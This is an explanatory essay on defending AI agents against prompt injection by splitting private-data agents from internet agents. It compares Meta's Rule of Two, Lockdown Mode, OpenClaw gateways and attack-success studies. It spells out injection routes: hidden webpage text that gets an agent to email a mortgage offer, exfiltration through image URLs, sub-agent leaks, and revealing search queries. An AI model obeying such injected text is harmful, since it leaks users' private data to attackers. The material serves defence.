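# Separating AI agents that hold private data from AI agents that use the internet

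## How an agent leaks private data, and what separation takes away

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop to reach a goal a user has set. A tool is any software the model can operate by writing a request in an agreed format, such as a file reader, a web browser, or an email program. Companies and private users now give agents a good deal of office work, and much of it involves documents the user would not show to a stranger. An outsider may be able to get those documents without breaking into anything, just by putting a few sentences where the agent will read them.

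One way to guard against leaks is to run two separate kinds of agent, one that holds private data but has no access to the open internet, and one that has internet access but holds no private data. This is inconvenient, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how leaks happen and how often current models leak data.

### One stream of text

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the loop in which an agent works. The agent receives standing instructions from its developer and a request from its user. The model then writes a tool call, which consists of the name of a tool and the values to run it with. Ordinary software runs the call and adds the result to the model's input. The model uses all of that input to write its next call, and the loop repeats until the task is done.

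The context window is the text that the model can take into account at one time. The model can use instructions, opened files and fetched web pages only if they are in it. A session is one run of the loop with one context window, and a new session starts empty except for what the user or the software carries over.

*Agentic AI and Security* (2025), a guide for software developers, describes the context as a single document that the model keeps extending. A web page goes into the same document as the user's request. Developers can add a note that the page is for information only, but nothing forces the model to heed it. Wang and colleagues attribute this weakness to the way a language model processes its whole context as one sequence, in which untrusted text can imitate trusted text. A conventional program has separate channels for separate inputs. Models are trained to give the user's words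 priority over a web page's, but they only tend to do so, and an attacker can look for wording that makes them fail.

A model that ignored every instruction in the material it reads would not be much use. Wang and colleagues point out that real agents often have to act on what they find, for example by following a project's configuration file. The model therefore has to judge which instructions in its context belong to the task, and attackers target that judgement.

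Prompt injection is text, placed in content an agent reads, that makes the agent follow someone other than its user. Willison, the programmer who coined the term, explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that he took it from SQL injection, where an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which the user tries to get a model past its safeguards. The victim of prompt injection is usually the user.

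### The mortgage offer

Suppose a woman has received a mortgage offer in a file that lists her name, address, income, loan amount and interest rate. She asks an agent to read it, compare her rate with those that lenders publish on the web, and write to her broker. The agent can open files in her folder, load web pages and send email.

An attacker has added a paragraph to one of the rates pages, perhaps in white text on a white background. In it, the attacker claims that the site can show rates for the reader's own case only after receiving the current offer at a certain email address. The leak then takes four steps.

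1. The agent opens the offer, and its full text enters the context.
2. The agent loads the rates page, and the attacker's paragraph enters the same context.
3. The model works out what to do next, takes the paragraph for a part of the job, and writes a call to the email tool with the offer attached and the attacker's address filled in.
4. The software executes the call. The agent carries on, compares the rates and writes to the broker.

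The woman gets the letter she asked for and may never learn of the other one. Disguising the theft as a prerequisite for the user's task is a well-tried technique. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a successful attack in which a made-up access policy requires the agent to invite an outsider into the company's chat workspace before it can continue with the user's request.

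Even without an email tool, an agent that only reads the web can leak data. To load anything from the web, a browser sends an address to a server, and the address can contain data. If the agent requests an image whose address includes the loan amount, whoever runs the server can read the amount in its log. *Agentic AI and Security* concludes that any internet access can leak data.

Alibaba Cloud made similar requests outside the laboratory, sending AI agents prompts that sought local data and operating instructions. The company used these prompts to combat abuse of its services, and said in December 2026 that it would stop sending them, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing injection tools aimed at agents.

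### Three conditions and two modes

In a June 2025 essay, Willison attributes the danger to a combination of three conditions, which he calls the lethal trifecta. The agent can read private data, it takes in content that strangers may have written, and it has some way to send information out. An agent that meets all three can leak private data. Removing any one of them would prevent the leak in the mortgage example.

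If the offer isn't in the agent's context, the agent may still follow the attacker's paragraph, but it has no offer to send. If the agent never loads a page that strangers can write on, it never reads the paragraph. If it has no email or web access, step 3 can still go as the attacker hoped, but the agent can't send the offer out. The second remedy is the hardest to be sure of, because private sources can contain untrusted text too. Anyone can email the woman, and someone else wrote the lender's file.

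Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had shown such leaks, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. He notes that the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. That removed one of the conditions for a leak but left the model about as vulnerable to prompt injection as before.

Separation does the same thing in advance and permanently. Below, **private mode** means a deployment that can read private data but cannot reach the open internet. **Internet mode** means a deployment that can reach the open internet but holds no private data or credentials (passwords, access keys and the like). A **mixed setup** is a deployment, or a set of linked deployments, that combines private data, untrusted content and external communication. The agent in the mortgage example is a mixed setup. So is any agent with the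 GitHub connector Willison describes, a single tool that could read strangers' public comments, open private code and publish the result.

The mortgage job might be split between two agents. An agent in internet mode collects the published rates in a file. The woman passes the file to an agent in private mode, which reads the offer and drafts the letter. The attacker's paragraph may well be in the file, and it could spoil the comparison, for example by steering her towards a bad lender. But it cannot get the offer to the attacker, because the agent in private mode has no way to send it there. The split does not fully solve the problem of communication, because the letter still has to reach the broker.

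The protection does not rely on the model's judgement. In a properly built private mode, a successful injection leaks no more to the internet than a failed one. The case for separation therefore depends on how often models fall for injection. If they almost never did, separation would be a daily nuisance with little benefit.

### How well models resist

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, a group from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions, reported attacking 12 published defences with methods fitted to each. Most of the defences had been published with attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded against most of them more than 90% of the time. The automated attackers repeatedly revised a text based on how the defended system reacted to it. For Meta SecAlign, a model specially trained to resist injection, the attack success rate rose from 2% on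 a fixed set of attacks to 96% with the fitted ones.

A worried company is most likely to buy a detector, a separate model that classifies incoming text as safe or unsafe before the agent acts on it. Nasr and colleagues tested four detectors, and the automated attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth. Many of the texts that succeeded looked harmless. One presented deleting a file as the way to log a calendar change under a new company policy, and a detector strict enough to stop that would also stop a lot of ordinary office writing. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks. Willison was harsher a few months earlier, arguing that a vendor's promise to catch 95% of attacks isn't good enough because 95% is a failing grade in web security.

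Nine months later, the results were very different. Anthropic commissioned the testing firm Trajectory Labs to run 72 injection scenarios, ten times each, against coding agents that could also operate a browser. A successful attack would have done something irreversible, such as leaking data or making a fraudulent payment. Anthropic published the results in August in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In auto mode, probes scan incoming text for injections and a classifier checks the agent's actions in place of the user. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% of attempts succeeded in Codex's comparable Auto-review mode, and 19.03% succeeded with that review switched off.

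Some details qualify this. The attackers had developed their texts against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and used them unchanged on the others. OpenAI had already released a newer Auto-review by the time the results came out. The Claude models did nearly as well with auto mode off, when 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average, so the test shows very little about what auto mode adds for them. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July, the month of the test, that four research teams had broken agents in four different ways within ten days, and Claude for Chrome was among the targets.

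Newer models have improved further on fixed collections of attacks. The security company Gray Swan maintains a benchmark of about 1,800, which it selected from public competitions of the kind that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an estimated 8.5% chance that an attacker with 15 attempts gets through, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For Claude Fable 5.1 the figure is 1.0%, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of September. (Fable 5.1 is itself no longer the newest: Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed in November.)

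The September system card also reports much worse results against a stronger automated attacker, which Gray Swan built for coding tasks. Gray Swan trained it on 40 scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. It succeeded in 56.87% of its attempts on Fable 5.1, and in 12.80% when Anthropic switched on its injection probes. All the successes came through an older model, Opus 4.8, which takes over when a safety filter blocks Fable 5.1 from answering. Users are still exposed, because either model may answer them.

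The contrast between the two tests is starkest for Opus 5, which was one of the three models with no failures in 720 attempts in July. In September, the stronger attacker succeeded against it in 90.93% of attempts with thinking switched on, and in 18.21% with the probes running. In both cases, the attacker found at least one working attack for each of the 40 scenarios. The two tests used different tasks, and the September test did not include auto mode's check on outgoing actions, but a rise from zero to about 90% is hard to attribute to anything but the stronger attacker.

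Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested that idea directly in November, in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026). They had 16 attacking agents work together on each of 100 scenarios, sharing notes, a table of the best texts so far, and a total of 320 attempts. They also varied the attacking model. Google's Gemini 4 Argon withstood 150 attempts by weaker attackers in at least 96% of scenarios. When the attacker was another copy of Gemini 4 Argon, that fell to 87% after 150 attempts and 66% after all 320. The stronger attacker was better at making the foreign action look like a step the user's task needed, which is the trick used on the rates page.

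The experiment ran with Google's defences outside the model turned off, and the injected goals were harmless, such as logging someone's vital signs in the middle of a tutoring task. A model that follows an injected instruction to log vital signs might still refuse to send out a mortgage offer. Kurakin and colleagues respond that an attacker can build a harmful action from steps that each look innocent.

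### What a low rate is worth

The best result was zero successes in 720 attempts. If those attempts were independent draws from the attacks that the woman with the mortgage will face, the usual 95% upper limit on the true success rate would be about 3/720, or 0.4%. But they were 72 scenarios repeated ten times each, and repeats of one scenario tend to have the same outcome. Counted by scenario, the limit is nearer 3/72, or about 4%. Both limits also assume that future attacks resemble the tested ones, and an attacker who adapts will try to make that assumption false. Nasr and colleagues point out that failing to break a defence in an evaluation doesn't prove that it is robust.

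Repeated attempts also raise the chance of a breach. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, then at least one of *k* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Real attempts are not quite independent. VentureBeat reported that attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, doing screen-based tasks without safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. If the attempts had been independent, the chance of a breach would have passed 99% by the 24th. So attacks succeed quickly in some situations and only after many attempts in others, and a user can't tell from an average which kind of situation she is in.

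An attacker can also spread the attempts over many victims. Anthropic's system card makes this point about email, where one message sent to a thousand inboxes reaches every agent that summarises them. On the Gray Swan benchmark, a single attempt against Fable 5.1 succeeds 0.1% of the time. If a hundred thousand agents with private files loaded a poisoned rates page and the same rate held, about a hundred offers would leak.

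There is a reasonable case that separation is nonetheless losing its value. Within a year, the best agents went from having their defences beaten nine times in ten to almost always withstanding professional attackers. In Anthropic's September browser test, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 in any of 110 scenarios with auto mode on. The attackers in the alarming experiments also had advantages that real ones mostly lack. Anthropic notes that an outsider does not normally know the target's exact setup and risks detection with every further attempt. Separation, meanwhile, takes effort on every task, including the great majority that nobody attacks. Anthropic followed similar reasoning in making auto mode the default, though it grants that auto mode "does not eliminate risk".

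I̶t is a good argument about the ordinary user on an ordinary day.

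## How the two modes are defined and enforced

Separation protects a user only if her agents really are separate, and product descriptions often leave that unclear. She needs a definition to check each agent against, and a mechanism that enforces it even after a prompt injection has taken control of the model. Meta published such a definition in October 2025.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) names three properties that an agent can have:

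- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent may have no more than two of these within one session. Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a file, a database record or a hotel booking. If a job needs all three and the agent can't start a new session partway through, the agent must not work autonomously. At a minimum, its actions need a person's approval or another reliable check. Meta wants developers to follow the rule until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. The rule's name comes from a similar policy for Google's Chromium browser, and part of the idea comes from Willison's lethal trifecta.

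Property C is broader than the trifecta's third condition, which covers only data theft and so misses cases such as an agent wiping a database on an attacker's instructions. In *Prompt injection*, Willison (2025) welcomed the rule for closing that gap.

Meta illustrates the rule with Email-Bot, an imaginary agent that reads, summarises and answers its user's mail. A spam message contains instructions to collect the contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. The attack works because the bot has all three properties, and Meta describes three ways to stop it. In the BC configuration, the bot reads mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends, so the spam never enters its context. In the AC configuration, the bot has no sensitive data, perhaps because it runs in a test environment, so the injection gains the attacker nothing of value. In the AB configuration, the bot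 can write only to trusted recipients, or a person must check each draft before it is sent.

In practice, "removing" a property often means restricting it. Meta's example of an AB agent is a travel assistant that searches the web and holds the user's personal details. It can book and pay, but a human must confirm each action. It can load web pages only at addresses that trusted sources have returned, not at addresses it has composed itself. This prevents it from leaking a loan amount by putting it in the address of an image. The AC example is a research assistant that fills in forms and sends requests anywhere on the web, using a browser that starts without any saved logins. The BC example is a coding agent that changes a company's live systems and reads only material that has passed a filter based on who wrote it.

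Each of these restrictions can fail. Meta mentions that a user may click through a warning without reading it. The filter in the BC configuration looks even weaker. The security blog mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) asks how Email-Bot can tell spam from mail it can trust. A friend's address doesn't make an email trustworthy, because friends forward other people's text and sometimes lose control of their accounts.

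The same blog raises the question of whether "state" includes the agent's own memory. Suppose an agent reads a poisoned page on Monday and saves a note based on it. On Tuesday it starts a new session, opens private files and reads the note. The attacker's text is now in its context, even though it has loaded no web page that day. A user who applies the rule session by session therefore has to count saved notes as untrusted input.

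### Willison's objection to the AC pair

Meta's original diagram labelled every combination of two properties "safe". Willison soon objected to that label for the AC pair, because an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even if it has no private data. He saw no easy fix, since an exception for one pair would make the rule less simple.

Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers every sensitive system as well as private data. An agent without B can write and communicate freely, "but not with any systems that matter" for its user's security. For example, it might run in a tight sandbox (a restricted environment for running software). Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

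Ayzenberg's reply rescues the rule by relying more on the definition of B. Someone now has to decide which systems matter, which is awkward for an agent on the open web because it can reach many systems that matter to other people. An injected instruction could make it post abuse under a news article or place many false orders with a small shop. Meta lists the spread of spam among the threats that the rule isn't meant to cover. The AC pair therefore protects the user's secrets, but protecting third parties requires other safeguards.

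### Where the two modes fit

Internet mode is an AC configuration, with every credential counted under B.

Private mode is an AB configuration, not BC, because the agent reads untrusted text even without the web. The user's papers include other people's emails and documents, and any of them may contain an injection. A BC design has to sort the hostile texts from the harmless ones, and a single mistake can cause a leak. Private mode is designed on the assumption that some hostile text will get in, so it depends on blocking **egress**, the network traffic that leaves a machine or sandbox.

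Private mode is more permissive than Meta's AB in one respect. An agent that tidies the woman's mortgage folder changes state, so under Meta's wording it has all three properties even on a computer with no network connection. It can't leak the offer, but an injected email could make it delete the offer or alter the interest rate in her notes. Closed egress doesn't prevent this, so she needs to keep backups, give the agent read-only access to the originals, or approve its changes.

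Meta also allows an agent to make a one-way switch between configurations within a session, provided it loses its means of communication before it opens internal systems. The two modes follow a simpler arrangement, which fixes each agent's configuration before it starts.

### Where the wall can stand

Telling an agent to stay off the internet does not enforce the separation, because prompt injections are designed to override such instructions. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, distinguishes instructions, which may guide behaviour, from independent controls, which contain it. The guide also warns that the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools and runs the agent loop, does not isolate anything by itself, so isolation has to come from the environment in which the harness runs.

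A fresh session is the easiest barrier to set up. It clears the mortgage offer from the context before the agent begins to browse. But the new session usually has the same tools and disk as the old one, so an injected instruction can lead the agent to open the offer again. Facts can also carry over through memory features, which are designed to do this, or accidentally through transcripts. OpenClaw, a personal assistant that people run on their own computers and talk to through chat apps, saves its sessions as files that any program with access to the folder can read.

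A tool list is a stronger control because the harness, which is ordinary software, refuses calls to any tool the user hasn't allowed, however cleverly a prompt is worded. But a single allowed tool can do many things. A shell, which runs typed commands, can upload a file as well as list a folder, and OpenAI warns in its guide that a shell with unrestricted outbound network access can bypass higher-level controls. Tools can also change after the user approves them. For example, an update may add a write action to a connector that could previously only read.

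An agent may also be able to start another agent that has the tools it lacks. Willison (2025), in *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, describes an attack that the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated on Antigravity, Google's programming environment. Text in one-pixel type on a web page made the agent collect credentials and code from the user's workspace. A browser sub-agent then leaked them by visiting a malicious site. An agent's tool list therefore has to cover every agent it can call.

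With a container, the operating system enforces the limits instead of the harness. It runs the agent's processes in an enclosure where they can reach only chosen files and, if the user sets it up that way, only chosen network connections. These limits also apply to shell commands. The agent can still reach whatever the user connects to the container, and she has to connect something for it to work on. OpenClaw's sandbox can give tools no access to the agent's workspace (the default), read-only access, or full access. It also refuses to connect folders that commonly hold keys and passwords. A container with an open network connection can still serve for internet mode, since it keeps private files out of reach, but it is useless for private mode because the data can leave through the network.

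A separate operating-system user has much the same strengths and weaknesses. The operating system checks the permissions on every file, so an agent running under one user account can't open files reserved for another. But both accounts normally share the network connection and may also share folders, and programs listening on the same machine may accept requests from either account.

Agents on separate machines have no disk in common, but synchronisation can still copy private data between them without any attacker's help. If the woman's laptop and the internet agent's computer both sync the same cloud folder, the offer will appear on both. Browser sync can copy passwords in the same way. A user can also connect the machines on purpose and forget about it. For instance, OpenClaw can run commands on a Mac that the user has paired with it, so an internet agent on a rented server could reach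 the files on her laptop.

None of these barriers limits what an agent can do on a website where it is logged in. The website has to enforce the separation there, by checking which account is making the request and what that account may do. An internet agent with its own email address can't read the woman's mail. But if it uses the browser profile in which she is signed in to her bank, running it on a separate machine helps little, because the bank will treat the agent as her. OpenAI's guide also points out that access tokens may remain valid after a task is stopped, and recommends short-lived credentials that work for only one task.

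Private mode needs an egress rule, which limits where the agent can send traffic. A firewall or proxy outside the agent's sandbox enforces the rule by allowing traffic only to listed destinations, even if the model has been misled. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a setting like this that lets developers choose which domains and types of request to allow. Allowing only requests that fetch pages is safer than also allowing uploads, but an agent can still leak data by including it in a page's address.

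The list of allowed domains needs careful thought. If anyone can open an account on an allowed site and upload files to it, an attacker can put the key to his own account in the injected text, and the agent will upload the offer to that account. The list usually includes the model's provider too. Unless the model runs on the user's own hardware, her prompts and the contents of opened files go to that company, so she has to trust it with them. Her firewall should allow only the requests that run the model and block other services at the same domain.

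An image link in an agent's answer can carry private data past the firewall. The agent may run in a sealed sandbox while the user reads its answers in an app on her phone. When the app loads the image, it uses the phone's own connection and sends out any data contained in the image's address. The egress rule therefore also has to cover the app that displays the answers.

Internet mode thus relies mainly on the barriers around files and accounts, and private mode on control of the network.

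### OpenClaw's separate gateways

An OpenClaw installation centres on a gateway, a program that receives messages, stores settings and credentials, and passes work to one or more agents. OpenClaw's *Security* recommends one gateway for each "trust boundary", meaning a person or group whose members trust one another. If users do not all trust one another, it advises separate gateways with separate credentials, ideally under separate operating-system users or on separate hosts.

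The advice is about people who might misuse a shared assistant. Anyone who can message an agent can steer all its tools, and session labels don't prevent this because the gateway uses them to route messages, not to check permissions. But the developers also acknowledge that web pages, emails and attachments can carry a stranger's instructions to an agent even when only its owner can message it. A user can therefore apply the same split to her own agents, with one gateway for her private files and another for the open web.

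Within a single gateway, OpenClaw suggests three common agent profiles:

| Profile | Files and commands | Web and messaging | Nearest configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | Full access, no sandbox | No special restriction | All three properties |
| Family | Sandbox; can read files, can't change them or run commands | No browser | AB |
| Public | Sandbox; no file access, no commands | No browser; can send chat messages | AC |

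The personal profile is a mixed setup similar to what a new user gets. Sandboxing is off until the user turns it on, and in the default setup for a single trusted user, commands run on the host computer without approval. OpenClaw calls this an intentional choice for a personal assistant.

The family profile, which allows only a tool for reading files, comes closest to private mode. It falls short because the example has no egress rule and the agent's answers go out through whatever chat service the family uses. The public profile holds no files, but it can't browse either, so it is poorly suited to collecting mortgage rates. For that job, the user would have to add a browser and remove the tools for reading and messaging other sessions, which can reveal transcripts, according to OpenClaw.

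Two gateways are preferable to two profiles for several reasons. Plugins run inside the gateway's process, so a bad one can affect every agent behind it. A gateway's main access token gives full control over it, even if the caller requests narrower permissions. By default, the gateway also stores all its agents' credentials and transcripts in one folder. Running two gateways on separate machines with different tokens removes all of these connections between the two groups of agents, but it means maintaining a second installation.

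The agent's accounts also need to be kept separate. For an agent that a company's staff share, OpenClaw recommends a dedicated machine, virtual machine or container, with its own operating-system user, browser profile and accounts. It advises against signing the agent in to a personal Apple or Google account or a personal password manager. Mixing personal and company identities on one installation would, in its words, collapse the separation. OpenClaw's browser tool has its own profile for the same reason. The tool can also attach to a browser that is already running, but OpenClaw warns that the agent can then act as the user wherever that browser is signed in.

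The software includes a command that checks an installation for risky settings, but the user has to build the partition herself, which is a lot to expect of someone who only wants help with a mortgage.

### Lockdown Mode

ChatGPT has an optional setting, Lockdown Mode, that is close to private mode. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it in February for enterprise, education and healthcare plans. OpenAI intended it for executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and thought most users wouldn't need it. In June, OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts.

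Lockdown Mode blocks several ways that data could leave ChatGPT. ChatGPT reads stored copies of web pages instead of loading live ones, so no request leaves OpenAI's own network. According to OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, ChatGPT also stops retrieving images from the web and may not display images in its answers. Deep research and agent mode are off. Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace, can't access the network, and ChatGPT can't download files for analysis. On personal accounts, the setting also blocks live connections to outside services and actions that change things in connected apps when they conflict with its protections.

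This is an AB configuration, and it is fairly convenient because the woman could upload her offer and ask ChatGPT to compare it with stored copies of the lenders' pages in one chat. One of the copies might contain the attacker's paragraph, and OpenAI warns that such text can still make an answer wrong. But ChatGPT would have no email tool for sending the offer and no way to contact the attacker's server. The drawback is that the rates may be out of date.

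Lockdown Mode does not change memory, file uploads, conversation sharing or whether OpenAI may train on conversations. Memory deserves the most caution, because a detail that ChatGPT saves in a locked chat could come up later in an unlocked one. Lockdown Mode also has no effect on Codex's network access, which developers control separately, so it does not protect private documents that someone opens in Codex.

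The user can also turn the setting off for a single chat. On the web, she selects the label in the message box and then "Turn off for this chat". Her other chats stay locked, but the one she unlocks may well be the one containing the offer, because that is where she will notice that something doesn't work.

Lockdown Mode is stricter in workspaces that an organisation manages. An administrator creates a Lockdown Mode role and assigns people to it. The role's restrictions apply even if another role grants a member the restricted capability. Only a workspace owner can restore access, by removing the member from the lockdown role.

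The managed form, however, can be looser than the personal one in its treatment of connected apps. It does not automatically disable every app. Administrators choose which apps and actions remain, so how closed a managed workspace is depends on their choices. OpenAI advises against any use of untrusted apps, and against write actions in trusted apps if an attacker might see the result, such as a comment on a public page. Reading through a trusted app is less likely to let data out, but it brings in more data worth stealing.

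OpenAI says that Lockdown Mode substantially reduces the risk of a leak but doesn't guarantee against one. The remaining risks it names include enabled apps and unforeseen combinations of features. In November, TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported that researchers had bypassed Lockdown Mode to reach a user's entire chat history, and that OpenAI had patched the flaw.

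### Browsing without the user's logins

Browser makers have worked on the other mode, in which an agent uses the internet without access to private data. A website recognises a signed-in user by a cookie, a small piece of data that her browser stores and sends back with each request. An agent that browses without her cookies is therefore not signed in to her bank's website.

ChatGPT Atlas, a browser that OpenAI launched in October 2025, let the user run its agent either on sites where she was signed in or in a logged-out mode. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* explains that the logged-out agent used none of her existing cookies and was not signed in to any of her accounts without her specific approval. In either mode, the agent could not download files or access other files on the computer, and Willison recorded that it also could not access saved passwords or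 ChatGPT's memories.

Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, recommended logged-out mode for every task that didn't need an account. He thought logged-in mode was best suited to narrow tasks on very trusted sites. Willison called logged-out mode "very smart" and said he often has coding agents browse that way. But he objected to leaving the choice to users, which he considered an unfair burden on almost anyone. Zenity Labs, a security research group, made the same complaint and added that most users don't know the risks.

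OpenAI announced in *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* that Atlas's last day would be 9 August 2026, less than a year after its launch, and directed users to the ChatGPT desktop app. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* that the app has a built-in browser that can log into accounts and download files, and a separate cloud browser on OpenAI's servers for remote agent tasks. According to 9to5Mac, the built-in browser also manages passwords and keeps its state between uses. OpenAI recommends its Chrome extension for tasks that need the user's signed-in sessions. The cloud browser runs on a different machine from the user's files, but it is in internet mode only as long as nobody signs in to anything there.

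The Brave browser always runs its AI agent in a separate profile, which it creates when the user enables the feature. Cookies, logins, caches and other site data don't pass between that profile and the user's regular one. The agent's windows look different from ordinary ones, and the agent can't start browsing until the user tells it to. The feature has been available in all of Brave's release channels since May 2026, but it is still an experiment that the user has to enable on a secondary settings page.

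Brave's default is the better design for most people because even a user who never thinks about security gets the isolated profile. But the separation covers only what her browser already holds, so if she signs in to her email in the agent's profile, the agent can access it. Brave says that its safeguards don't eliminate prompt injection, and it has a second model check whether the agent's actions match her request.

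She can also reveal her data in the request itself. If she includes her name, address and loan amount when she asks the agent to find a better rate, the agent has those details in its context before it loads the first page. Meta's research assistant has the same gap, because its design limits access to private information only "beyond the initial prompt". Cookie settings can't prevent this, so the plan should cover the wording of the request as well as the files and passwords.

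### The mortgage job, divided

The table assigns each part of the job under a strict partition. Some parts go to neither agent, because the woman can do them herself in a minute and an agent would need a dangerous credential to do them.

| Step or credential | Who gets it | What keeps it there |
|---|---|---|
| Signing in to the lender's site to download the offer | The woman | Neither agent has the password |
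| The mortgage offer | Private mode | The internet agent can't open the disk or account where it is stored |
| The request for current rates | Internet mode | She leaves out her name, address and loan details |
| Loading the lenders' pages | Internet mode | A separate browser profile with no logins |
| The file of collected rates | Internet mode, then private mode | She moves it across herself; the agents have no shared folder |
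| Comparing the rates with the offer | Private mode | Egress only to the model's provider |
| Earlier emails from the broker | Private mode, as saved copies | Egress stays closed, because the emails may contain injected text |
| Drafting the letter | Private mode | Egress only to the model's provider |
| Sending the letter | The woman | She reads it and sends it from her own email program |
| Email password or access token | The woman | Neither agent's machine or browser profile stores it |
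| Login for the synced cloud folder | The woman and private mode's machine | The internet agent's machine doesn't sync the folder; on private mode's machine, the agent can't use the sync program to send files out |
| Access key for the model's provider | A different key for each mode | Neither agent can read the other's settings |

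## What has to cross between the modes, and how

The divided mortgage job contains two **hand-offs**, meaning planned transfers from one mode to the other. A request for current rates goes to the internet agent, and a file of rates comes back. Without that file, the agent in private mode would have nothing to compare the offer with.

Plenty of office work needs both private data and the internet. *Escaping the Trifecta* (Duffield, 2026) describes an agent that fixes bugs in a company's live software. It needs production data, the company's real records, to see what went wrong, and web search to find out what an outside system's error message means.

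Some jobs use both private data and the internet but need very little to cross between the modes. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) examined an existing collection of research tasks that mix company files with the web, and found that an agent could usually do the two halves in parallel. In one task, the agent has to work out how a grocery chain could use a food-safety regulation to win customers' trust, and it can look up the regulation without opening the chain's files. A partition interferes little with a task like this, but it is a much greater obstacle when something in a private file determines what to look up.

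Information passed from the private-data agent to the internet agent can reveal private facts, and information passed back can carry a stranger's instructions. A design that handles one risk well may do nothing about the other.

### What a search query reveals

Gurung and colleagues built 1,001 chains of questions in which each answer supplies part of the next question. Most chains alternate between company files and web pages. They then gave the agent's web queries, in order, to a second language model playing a spy at the search provider. They gave this model no files or answers, and the test involved no prompt injection.

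In one example, the agent searches twice for the 2020 traffic growth of Lee's Market, a fictional grocer. It then finds the figure in a private file, and its next search, on another subject, contains "15%". Each query looks harmless by itself, but someone who reads all three can work out that the grocer's online traffic grew by 15%.

With a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, as the agent, the spy recovered at least part of a private fact in 34.0% of the test chains. A warning in the prompt lowered this to 25.5%, mainly because the agent searched less. Training the model only to answer correctly raised it to 51.8%. Training that also penalised queries that revealed private information lowered it to 6.5% and raised the share of chains solved from 48.7% to 58.1%. The model trained this way searched more often than the original but named the company in 16.8% of its queries, down from 42.9%.

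The low figure depends partly on which model looks for leaks. When Claude Opus 4.7 replaced the original spy and judge on 100 of the chains, it found leaks in 14.3% of them for the trained model, twice as many as the original judge found on the same chains. The spy also saw every query, which a real observer might not.

A partition doesn't remove this problem if the agent in private mode writes the searches and the internet agent only runs them. The search provider would learn a good deal about the woman with the mortgage from separate searches for lenders that accept small deposits, mortgages for self-employed dentists and house prices in a particular village. An injected agent could leak information this way deliberately and far more efficiently. Searches are safer when whoever writes them hasn't seen the files.

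### Browse first, then close the internet

One way to arrange that is to finish the searching before any private file opens, as in Meta's one-way switch from AC to B. Duffield applies the same idea to the bug-fixing agent:

1. A person passes a bug ticket to the agent, after removing any confidential details.
2. In the research phase, the agent searches the web as much as it likes. It may well meet injections, but it has no production data to give away.
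3. As soon as the agent wants to query production data, it loses the ability to search.
4. In the execution phase, it reads the data and writes a fix, typically as a pull request, a proposed change to the code.
5. If it needs the web again, a person reviews its context and decides whether to approve a return to research.

The first step matters because a ticket may quote a customer's records, which would complete the lethal trifecta before the research began. The code is also private, and Duffield leaves the company to decide whether the research phase may read it. Step 3 has to happen in the harness or the sandbox before the first private record enters the context.

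The switch doesn't empty the context, so a paragraph the agent picked up in step 2 is still there in step 4. That paragraph can no longer make the agent send anything to a website, but it could still make the agent put customer records into the pull request or a back door into the fix. If outsiders can see the company's code, the pull request is external communication, and someone has to check it as such.

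Browsing first also assumes that the agent knows what to look up before it has seen the data, and with bugs it often won't. Duffield expects this to be tolerable because the model probably learned in training much of what it would search for, and such agents need a few rounds of human feedback anyway. But step 5 asks a person to vouch for a context full of production data. That person could more safely type the puzzling error message into a fresh internet session, so that only one line crosses.

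### Two older rules about what a program has read

Financial firms had a rule like this long before AI agents existed. An analyst who has seen one company's secrets must not advise its competitor. Brewer and Nash, in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989), turned this rule into a model for computer systems. They sort company files into conflict-of-interest classes, such as banks or oil companies. A new analyst may open any file. Once he has opened Oil Company A's, he can't open Oil Company B's, but he can still open a bank's. The system has to record what each analyst has read, because that determines what he may read next.

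For an agent, the open internet and the private files would together form one such class. A strict Chinese Wall would bar the agent from the files once it had browsed the internet. Meta's switch is more lenient, because it lets web text into the private phase and forbids only movement in the other direction. That is enough to keep the private data secret, but the web text can still corrupt the agent's work.

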